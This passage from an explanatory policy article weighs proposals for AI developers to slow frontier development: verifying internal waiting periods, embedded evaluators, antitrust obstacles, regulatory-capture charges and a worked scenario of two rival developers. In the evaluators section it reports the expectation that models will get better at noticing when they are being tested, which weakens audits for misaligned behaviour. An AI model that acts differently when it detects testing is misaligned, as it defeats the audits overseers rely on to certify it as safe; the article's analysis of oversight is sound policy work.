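Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, but developers may use the models that matter most for self-improvement only internally for months. OpenAI's published scores included an internal model that scored higher still than GPT-6.2, which a rival relying on public products would have missed.

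Amodei's waiting period would be especially hard to check from outside, because it restricts what a company does with a model on its own computers. Inspectors would need records of which model worked on which experiments. They would also have to separate capabilities research from safety research, which the rule would exempt. Some work is both, such as building a tool that finds errors in training code, which makes training safer and faster. A company under pressure could therefore classify a good deal of capabilities research as safety research.

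Embedded evaluators are the most practical answer anyone has proposed. They could run a perplexity test on an unreleased model, read the logs and ask staff what they were working on. How well this works depends on their access, which Mowshowitz finds lacking. Pachocki also expects today's methods of auditing models for misaligned behaviour to work less well as models get better at noticing when someone is testing them. An honest company with full-time inspectors could therefore still certify a dangerous model, even if the inspectors had full access.

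### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

To a competition lawyer, an agreement among rivals to develop their products more slowly looks much like an agreement to produce less. American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a concern for safety is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an association's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous engineering.

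Alaga and Schuett singled out antitrust law among the obstacles to their scheme. Amodei also concedes that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and will need government support. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Even if the fear is exaggerated, the uncertainty may lead a company's lawyers to advise against a meeting that would have been legal.

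Without an agreement, each company can still admit evaluators, publish its scores or delay a model. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law that would restrict them all. A common safety standard is probably easier to defend than a common limit on the pace of development, since many industries have safety standards and customers benefit from them directly. The riskiest agreement is a private promise to stop at the same time or at the same score. A shared auditor doesn't remove that risk, because the developers have still agreed among themselves to stop.

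Coordinated pausing would avoid the antitrust problem if the law required it, as would Amodei's outline, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Congress could also exempt a narrow class of safety agreements. OpenAI's post doesn't specify a legal form for its common standards, so it is hard to say how much risk companies would take by adopting them.

### Objections to slowing down

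Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If each company already waits when it should, nobody needs a common rule. OpenAI wrote in its post that its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost". A company can accept that disadvantage for a few weeks, but Zuckerberg's example doesn't show that one would accept it for the months or years that a serious problem might take to fix.

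President Trump rejects a slowdown because of competition with China, and he said in September that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, according to Axios. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, which is one of his reasons for opposing a full pause. But according to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills to do so, including one on chip security.

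Others suspect that the companies asking for rules expect to profit from them. In 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wanted to shape the rules to protect itself. In June Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would revive the charge. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* later made it. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, the founder of an AI video company, argued in November that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers let those companies write them. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would control it.

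The charge gained some support in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of its lobbyists then promised to revise the draft's provisions on state laws. Anthropic had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. In his November essay, Amodei went further and wanted federal law to set mainly a minimum, with states free to do more in most areas. He also insisted that companies that obey the law should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A company looking for protection would be unlikely to ask for either. According to UA.News's summary, the economist Alex Tabarrok gives a different reply, that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry.

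Whether the leader gains also depends on the design. Stopping every developer on the same day preserves the leader's advantage, while stopping each one at the same capability level lets the followers catch up. Amodei prefers standards based on capability, so on this point they would hurt Anthropic more than its rivals if Anthropic were in the lead. They could still hurt a small newcomer, which would have to pay for evaluators and security before it had much revenue.

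Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's prospectus says Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers may have wanted that sentence to protect the company from shareholders, but it could also make a rival doubt the call's sincerity and wait for a law before slowing down.

### The proposals in the test scenario

Under coordinated pausing, developer A reports its model in month 0, and developer B, which is four months behind, stops related work. Both resume in month 9, when A's safeguards are ready. B reaches the capability in month 13 instead of month 4, so A keeps its four-month lead and B has had time to copy A's safeguards or build its own. If the scheme is voluntary and B refuses to stop, B still catches up in month 4.

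Under a law based on capability, A has to stop in month 0, while B may continue until it reaches the threshold in month 4. The agency then blocks B from going further and from releasing its model in month 6. If B starts its nine months of safeguard work only in month 4, it has to wait until month 13, while A resumes in month 9 and recovers its four-month lead. If B foresees the danger and starts on safeguards in month 0, both are ready in month 9 and A loses its lead. The law protects the public in either case and gives B a good reason to begin its safety work early.

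Amodei's waiting period would not be enough by itself. A 90-day wait would keep A from using its new model to build a successor until month 3, and B from doing the same between months 4 and 7. Both would lose the same amount of time, but B could still sell its unprotected model in month 6.

OpenAI's thresholds might miss the danger if developers applied only the monitoring test. Suppose developer A can observe everything its model does, but the model can guide a novice through making a weapon. A would pass the test while lacking the safeguards it needs against misuse by customers. The general rule requiring sufficient safeguards should still hold A back, provided that someone other than A decides what is sufficient.

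All of this assumes that the rule applies to B. If A is American and B is Chinese, a US law wouldn't bind B, and A would again be pausing alone. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so stopping completely for nine months would usually use up most or all of A's lead.
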